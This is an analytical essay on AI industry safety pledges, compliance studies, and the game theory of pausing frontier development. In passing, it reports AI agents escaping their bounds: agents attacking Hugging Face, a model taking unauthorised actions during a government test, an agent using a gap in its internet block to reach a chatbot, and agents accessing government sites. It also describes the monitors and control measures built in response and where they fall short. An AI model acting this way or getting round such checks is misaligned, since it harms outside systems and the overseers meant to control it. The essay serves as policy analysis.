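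A pledge can still make a law less likely without defeating a particular bill. After the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to legislation or describe what he wanted in it, but he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Vice President Vance also welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Both men seem to have already held this view, so the Accord probably gave them a better argument for it.

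Other politicians treated voluntary steps as a reason to legislate or a place to start. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, mentioned some companies' precautions while arguing for Warner's bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification. The Accord's signers had raised the possibility of a later law, but they set no date for one and did not promise to support it. Even so, they would now find it awkward to tell Congress that the Accord's controls are unworkable.

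Warnings may even increase the pressure for a law. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September, as alarm about AI spread, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The summer's attacks contributed much to that alarm, so Amodei's essay can be only part of the reason for the push. Developers also have a selfish reason to want a federal law, because it could free them from state rules and a voluntary pledge cannot.

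Economists have studied how companies can regulate themselves just enough that a law no longer seems worth campaigning for. Suppose a law would prevent $600 million of harm and cost the industry $500 million, and campaigners would have to spend $200 million in money and effort to get it passed. The public would be $400 million better off, so the campaign goes ahead. If the companies voluntarily prevent $450 million of the harm, the law would prevent only another $150 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners give up. The public is then $50 million better off than with the law, and the companies save money as long as their measures cost less than $500 million.

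Forestalling a law is therefore not always bad for safety. In this example, though, that holds only if the companies keep their promises after the campaigners stop pushing for a law, and if the pledge does not make the law harder to pass. If opponents in Congress can point to a signed accord, the campaign might cost $500 million instead of $200 million. The companies could then make the campaign pointless by preventing only slightly more than $100 million of harm, and the public would get about $100 million of benefit instead of a possible $400 million. Johnson's remarks show how a pledge could make a law harder to pass, although nobody can quantify their effect.

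The weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January are a better test of the Accord's effect on legislation than the events of 29 September. Cruz had said any committee vote on his bill with Klobuchar would have to wait until then, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to take up the issue then too. If senators who wanted a binding law in September cite the Accord as a reason to drop it, critics will have much better evidence that the pledge held back legislation.

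## Whether developers keep their safety promises

A pledge can substitute for a law only if companies keep it, and their record since 2023 is uneven. Developers have published most of the safety frameworks they promised and have paid for some expensive safeguards. But the leading developers have loosened their promises to stop at set danger points, and agents from the company that scored highest in the most detailed study of compliance attacked Hugging Face.

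Nearly all the promises that outsiders have checked are about safety practices, such as testing models, protecting them from theft, publishing reports and setting up internal controls. These are easier to check than a promise to be prudent, but a check alone doesn't show that the promise made any difference.

### The attribution problem

A kept promise has an effect only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and does so. If its engineers were already running those tests, the promise changed nothing. So even if every signer kept its promises, critics could still be right that signers build and release models as they would have anyway.

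A safety promise can make a developer more careful even if the developer breaks it. For example, a developer might promise ten tests and run six, when it would have run only two without the promise. Most of the published evidence is about whether companies complied, so it doesn't show whether the promises worked.

If a company changes its conduct soon after making a promise, or just before a deadline, and nothing else has happened in between, the promise is the most likely cause. But other events usually intervened in the summer of 2026, when the attacks by AI agents, the staff letter and preparations for two very large share sales all came within a few weeks of each other.

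Comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign is better still. Suppose ten developers promise to let outsiders test their models and ten promise nothing. Over two years, the number that allow such tests rises from four to eight among the signers and from two to five among the others. The others gained three without any promise, so the promise probably explains only one of the four gained among signers. This estimate could be too high, because careful companies are more likely to sign and may already have been improving faster. It could also be too low if non-signers copied the signers to compete for recruits, as Amodei hopes they will.

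Expensive actions are also better evidence that a promise changed what a developer did. Publishing a model's scores on a mathematics test is advertising, which a developer would do without having promised anything. Paying for months of security work that no customer asked for is harder to explain without a promise, although an embarrassing accident would also explain it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

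*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance. It covers eight commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The study splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every item, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

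On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which they list among eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table. Both averages are low, but companies have good reason not to publish details that would help thieves, so a low score could reflect limited disclosure rather than weak security.

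Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. Many of them raised that average by earning points simply because they made no models that generate images or sound. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The items on public reporting give better evidence of whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards companies for describing their models' abilities. Companies that did so kept their promise, but they would almost certainly have done the same without it.

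Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had refused to sign, so their study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The closest substitute is their comparison of early and late signers. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended. They suspect that the early signers' businesses suited the commitments better from the start. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since the company signed in July but scored only 37%, the same as several September signers.

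Some scores are too low and others too high. Work that a company did but never published received no credit, although the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did. On vague commitments, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

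### Late and missing safety reports

A safety report can fail its intended readers if it is published too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

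OpenAI's explanation is better. The commitments both companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. GPT-4.1 did not meet that threshold, but there is a strong case that Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Calling a release experimental also does little for safety when the public can use the model, because people start looking for ways to misuse it on the first day.

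### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for, how much risk it considers too much, and what it will do if a model reaches that point. Four more companies joined later. The original signers had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology.

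At Seoul, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). This commitment was much stronger than anything in the Accord.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the signers when the deadline passed and found that ten of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The count had improved a little by December 2025, when 12 of the 20 companies that had by then signed had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signers that had published nothing of the kind, including the French developer Mistral.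 Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The promise required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published frameworks in 2023, before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first ones in early February 2025, within days of the deadline. Nothing else that month explains why four rivals would finish the same kind of document at once. This is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment with a deadline changed what developers did, even if it changed only whether they published a document. xAI published only a draft and finished the final version about three months later than it had said it would.

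The documents are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Aviation is a demanding standard for an industry this young, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore have done far better with methods a competitor had already adopted.

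Vague wording explains much of the shortfall. For important decisions, such as whether to pause development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so each could become more reckless without breaking its own rules if the rest of the industry did too. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept such a commitment.

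The study covers companies' written frameworks but not their practices. A developer could follow excellent procedures that its framework omits, or publish a good framework that its engineers ignore.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of March 2023, tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under human control.

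The reviewers relied mainly on public material and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered the survey. It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. One of them, Stuart Russell, signed the 2023 pause letter. A less worried panel might have given every company higher marks, but the ranking would probably be similar, since Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first using a quite different method. Mistral objects that the index penalises developers who let anyone download and adapt their models, because their customers add many of the safety controls themselves.

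The index allows a rough version of the comparison that Wang and colleagues couldn't make, because two of the nine companies never signed at Seoul.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
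| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |

The top five companies for safety frameworks all signed the commitments, but the table gives little evidence that signing by itself makes much difference. Z.ai signed and got the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Mistral also signed and did no better than DeepSeek, a non-signer. Country and size may explain the pattern as well as signing does. The comparison is also limited because there are only two non-signers, and one of them, DeepSeek, joined a similar set of Chinese commitments.

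The grades have not improved much over time. The institute's previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* in December 2025, graded eight of the same companies. Since then, four of their grades have fallen, one has risen and three have stayed the same. The institute changes its indicators between editions, so small shifts in grades may mean nothing. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. This is plausible because a low public grade can embarrass a company in front of recruits, but Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing that the survey has influence.

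Outside graders can easily miss the faults that matter most. In the July edition, the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests than its rivals and worked with various outside testers. That month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its tests had led to the attack on Hugging Face. Both could be accurate, because the reviewers could see how many tests OpenAI ran but not whether it ran them in a secure place.

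### Anthropic's change of policy

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger points. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Anthropic's change is the best known.

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the new version, Anthropic explains that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without strong ones, the result might be "a world that is less safe".

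This is a serious argument, similar to Amodei's case against slowing down alone. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and it did not make the promise depend on what they did. The difference by 2026 was that its models were much closer to the point where keeping the promise might have required a sacrifice. A promise to stop is most valuable at that point, and Anthropic withdrew it beforehand, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept its word.

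The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed at Seoul. Companies there promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for when competitors are reckless. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds, but then the promise adds no limits beyond those a company has already set for itself.

Anthropic at least withdrew the promise openly, so customers and rivals knew it no longer applied. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification or a list of changes, which leaves outsiders to compare the old and new versions themselves.

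In mid-August 2026, Anthropic argued that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it revealed that it had in fact paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did so after two incidents in July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

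Anthropic paused some of its work six months after it had stopped promising to do so. A critic could fairly say that the promise never governed the company's conduct, while a supporter could say that the company behaves better than its policy requires. On either view, the incidents are a better explanation for the pause than any document Anthropic had signed.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

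OpenAI at least partly kept a difficult promise in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, the highest of which is Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

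OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The company said its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra had also stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

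OpenAI had also greatly expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the work. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

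These measures were expensive and came soon after OpenAI decided that Astra might have crossed a threshold the company had set itself. That is close to what one would hope for from a working commitment. But OpenAI gives the attack on Hugging Face as an equal reason for the slowdown. Immediately after the attack, before it announced anything about Astra, it stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. A company with no framework might have responded to the attack in the same way.

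OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence that the framework itself had an effect. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack, yet it applied its strictest security rules to the model, citing the possible Critical rating. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it had not done for its other models. If OpenAI had been reacting only to the Hugging Face attack, it would have had less reason to single out a model that wasn't involved. Still, any sensible engineer would have worried more about a stronger model after seeing what a weaker one could do, so the framework can explain only part of OpenAI's response.

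The two-week pause in training is harder to credit to the framework, because Anthropic also paused and had no such promise in force. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be seen acting. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. It says it needs a broader approach that covers training as well as release, and most of the current text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were theoretical. Those are good reasons for a revision, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have now reopened their rules at about the time those rules began to matter. The revision will strengthen the promise if it makes OpenAI slow down at the same level of danger or a lower one. But if OpenAI raises the Critical threshold just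 as models reach it, the reviewers' complaint about goalposts will apply to the company again.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On the day the executives signed the Accord, the *New York Times* reported, in Basu's summary, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

Wang and colleagues had found a sign of this problem much earlier. One of the promises of 2023 was to empower the teams responsible for trust and safety. To earn the point for this item, one of 30 in the study, a company had to show that it had such a team and gave it either adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did, and even OpenAI, which scored highest overall, missed the point. The other safeguards depend on this one, because a company can run every test it promised and still be unsafe if managers are free to ignore the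 results.

OpenAI's August statement partly explains what went wrong. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored all the runs in which models used tools. That suggests OpenAI misjudged where the danger lay rather than being indifferent to it. But the mistake is harder to excuse if staff warned executives about the danger and were ignored. Altman said on the day of the newspaper's report that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which, if he meant it, was an admission that the company could not yet do so.

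The report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise, because the commitment to empower safety teams is so general that executives could repeatedly overrule a team and still claim to have empowered it. But the case shows why a high compliance score is weak evidence of safety.

### The Accord's internal layers

None of the Accord's deadlines has passed, so nobody can say whether its signers have kept it. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, they have so far mostly agreed on the timetable, and they did not do that until seven weeks after the White House task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October.

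OpenAI and Anthropic have made substantial changes, including controls of the type the Accord describes, but they made them before signing it, so the Accord can't have caused them. OpenAI had announced its new monitoring by 18 August. By early September, Anthropic had built a system that scans a model's actions during a task, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from a test, and alerts a person. The company had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and in April it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

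They may also not be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's 30-minute limit illustrates his point, because a fast agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

The Accord could have more effect on companies that had less in place. A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues provides a useful baseline, because all six of the Accord's signers had published frameworks by then. Seven of the 12 companies in the study scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only five scored above zero, so at least one of the six signers scored zero. Most of the 12 also described no senior executive with specific responsibility for risk, and only Anthropic documented such a role in detail. If a signer that had no internal check on its safety work in 2025 has one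 in January 2027, it will be reasonable to give the Accord some of the credit.

The wording agreed in December makes this a little easier to satisfy. In September, the internal team's job was to check the controls and monitoring, but Stan reports that the White House now describes it as monitoring model safety. Engineers who monitor models for bad behaviour are part of the controls, and a separate team should be checking whether they do it well. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming its existing monitoring staff.

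Outsiders may also struggle to find out what has changed. Companies have specifically agreed to announce only one of the five steps with dates, a roadmap for their technical controls. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise. For the Accord, that report would come at the end of March 2027, but the signers have not promised one.

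The board committees will need the same scrutiny. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, so a meeting in January would be routine there. A first meeting would be a real change at a company whose directors have never reviewed its safety controls, but how much it achieved would depend on how free the directors were to object. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

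## Whether calls for a pause slow development

Most of the promises developers have kept are about procedure, such as publishing a framework or bringing in outside testers. Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice, because a developer may lose customers and staff to any rival that keeps going. An executive who signs a pause letter but carries on at full speed may be insincere, or may want everyone to slow down but see no use in doing it alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a letter could change that executive's behavior.

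### Two rival developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows one developer's payoffs, which cover everything it cares about, including profit and avoiding a catastrophe. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 in the first version, 4 in the second | 1 |

In both versions, each developer would rather both slow than both race. In the first version, which game theorists call a stag hunt, a developer's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. A developer that puts the chance at 40% will race, because racing yields 1.4 and slowing only 1.2. If a letter raises its estimate to 60%, it will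 slow, because slowing then yields 1.8 and racing 1.6.

The second version is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the payoff from slowing. Even a developer that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing, so even a believable letter can't help. Both developers race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Slowing becomes the better choice only if racing carries a penalty of more than 1, such as a fine or a lost government contract.

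Repeated play can sometimes make the penalty unnecessary. Suppose the developers play the second version every six months, and each will race for good once it has caught the other racing. A developer that races then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps slowing gets 3 every round. Slowing is better if the chance of another round is above one third. But each developer has to be able to detect the other racing, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. The threat also fails if one round of racing is enough to win the contest.

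Even in the first version, a developer has good reason to doubt a rival's letter. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in such a game wants the other to cooperate regardless of its own plans. If its rival slows, a developer that means to slow gets 3 instead of 0, and one that means to race gets 2 instead of 1. Either kind of developer would therefore sign a letter in favour of slowing down.

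Holding back a valuable model is more convincing evidence that a developer intends to slow down than calling for a pause. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival intends to slow down. Suppose also that 80% of developers who intend to slow down would hold back a valuable model, but only 20% of those who intend to race would. If the rival holds one back, the developer's estimate rises to 73%, and it should slow down too.

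Trusting rivals to slow also gets harder as their number grows. If one rival that doesn't slow is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each is independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three rivals and 41% with four.

### Which version fits the AI industry

Racing alone is worth 4 if the winner survives and gains a lasting lead. It is worth less if the winner is likely to build something it cannot control, since its own staff and shareholders would suffer too. Two executives in the same market may therefore disagree about what racing is worth, and the one who worries less about the danger is more tempted to race. So a warning can discourage racing even if it doesn't specify who will slow down, provided it convinces rivals that winning is dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to convince them than any letter.

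The automation of AI research, by contrast, makes racing alone more valuable, because a small lead may grow into a large one if a developer can use today's model to build a better one. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers, who had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself.

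Among the leading American developers, the first version probably fits small slowdowns and the second fits large ones. A company that waits a few weeks risks little if its rivals do not follow, while one that stops for a year could fall behind permanently. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Amodei making a similar point about governments, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage and may greatly improve safety.

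OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests that the company does not expect trust to be enough. It wants developers to act collectively, but it also wants governments to make monitoring easier and "shift incentives", which in the game means adding a penalty to the developers' promise.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends racing on different grounds. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone is the worse choice, even for a company that finds a 20% chance of disaster appalling. The argument is valid on those numbers, but it assumes that competition from Anthropic does not make its rivals hurry. If rivals would take more care without that competition, and their chance of success rose to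 85%, Anthropic should stop.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to lead the field, Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still pull others towards safer practices.

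### Rivals in China

Amodei acknowledged in September that if American companies agree among themselves to slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Sebastian Raschka, who compares models' benchmark scores, calculated in early December that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider.

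With that lead, the payoff from slowing alone is not 0, because the leader can wait six weeks and still be in front. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead on Amodei's figures, and nearly half on Raschka's. Export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei wants the United States to keep, reduce the disadvantage of waiting by limiting how much Chinese developers can gain during a pause. Better security has the same effect, since a rival that can steal a model's weights has no lead to make up.

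If a pause would outlast the American lead over China, the prisoner's dilemma is the more realistic model. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. An American letter can hardly make anyone think Chinese developers are more likely to slow down, and no government can fine developers in both countries.

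Amodei ranks possible international agreements by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, a speed limit on models that improve themselves harder still, and a full slowdown or pause the hardest. The agreements governments are most likely to reach would therefore do little to slow development.

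Any agreement on the speed of development would also need inspectors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* says the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier models would complicate monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Its size may also help inspectors, because a huge data centre is hard to hide, but they would still have to find out whether the computers inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

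### After the 2023 letter

The 2023 pause letter called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer said it would comply. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have met the literal request for a while. But he presented this as OpenAI's existing plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. OpenAI also continued to extend GPT-4.

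In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a new family of models. It released the first of them in December and reported that the largest in the family beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it used. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Neither was generally as capable as GPT-4, so releasing them would not have broken the proposed pause. No government imposed the moratorium that the signers had asked for as a fallback.

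The letter could do little to change developers' expectations of one another, because few of its signers could slow AI development. A Google executive could learn nothing about OpenAI's plans from a professor's signature. Musk's signature gave developers more reason to expect restraint, but he launched xAI soon afterwards.

### September 2026

The 2026 calls came from people in a position to slow development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the July staff letter. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that laboratories might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable.

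Altman had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at an OpenAI staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026) reported this on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adding that rivals might be hard to persuade. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so heavy. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to want slower development, though that does not make its safety reasons false.

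Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman said that pacing meant slowing progress rather than stopping it. Progress would remain rapid, he said, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and the tradeoff would be well worth it.

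He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. This was more persuasive than agreeing with Amodei on social media, since a share sale could have raised an enormous sum. But OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, which would have made a sale awkward anyway.

The White House neither limited the pace of development nor penalized racing, either of which could have changed developers' incentives. Trump attacked the essay, and the Accord contains neither measure. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

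Sacks's dare may have been useful. Once the executives had publicly called for a slowdown, doing nothing would have hurt their reputations somewhat, and Sacks increased the potential damage by telling everyone what to watch for. But a developer could still hope to gain far more by winning the race than it would lose in reputation.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic". She suggested governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks, or limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres use. Either measure would penalise companies without requiring developers to trust one another.

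### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models on about 20 September, eight days after the executives' statements. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) attributes this to an agent that was supposed to look up information but found a gap in the system that blocked its internet access, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

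OpenAI called this incident less serious than the earlier ones, yet it suspended training and evaluation of its newest models and stopped them from using any tools. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. The pause did not affect the public versions of ChatGPT. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months.

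OpenAI seems to have become more willing to halt work. In July it did so only after an attack on another company, while in September it did so after an agent talked to a chatbot, although it was also disclosing that other agents had accessed government websites without permission. The September statements may have contributed to this change, but so could the lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the departures of safety staff. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the statements.

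The pause was short, and outsiders learned of its end late. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access. If both dates are right, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks by then, and a rival that had slowed down because it believed OpenAI was still paused would have been relying on outdated information.

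On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would act without authorisation.

About seven weeks later, in mid-November, the company released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model called Sol. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By that ranking, the two companies had the two strongest models on the market nine weeks after calling for slower progress. The calls may have delayed these releases, but customers would have had trouble noticing a slowdown.

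### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei's second essay describes the clearest case of a developer slowing down on its own. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

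Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

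The two-week wait slows development more as research gets faster. If each new model takes six months to build, the wait adds less than a tenth to the schedule. If AI systems could build each successor in two weeks, the wait would halve the pace. Under the rule, Anthropic could not go through more than 26 generations in a year, however fast its models worked. The rule therefore has little effect today but would have a large one in the situation that worries Amodei most, if the company still followed it then.

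| Step | What the company slowed | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models | Two weeks for one stage of training, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents in July |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | 11 days | An agent that got round an internet block |
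| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model might act without authorisation |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of new models in capabilities research | 14 days per model | A first step towards a speed limit |

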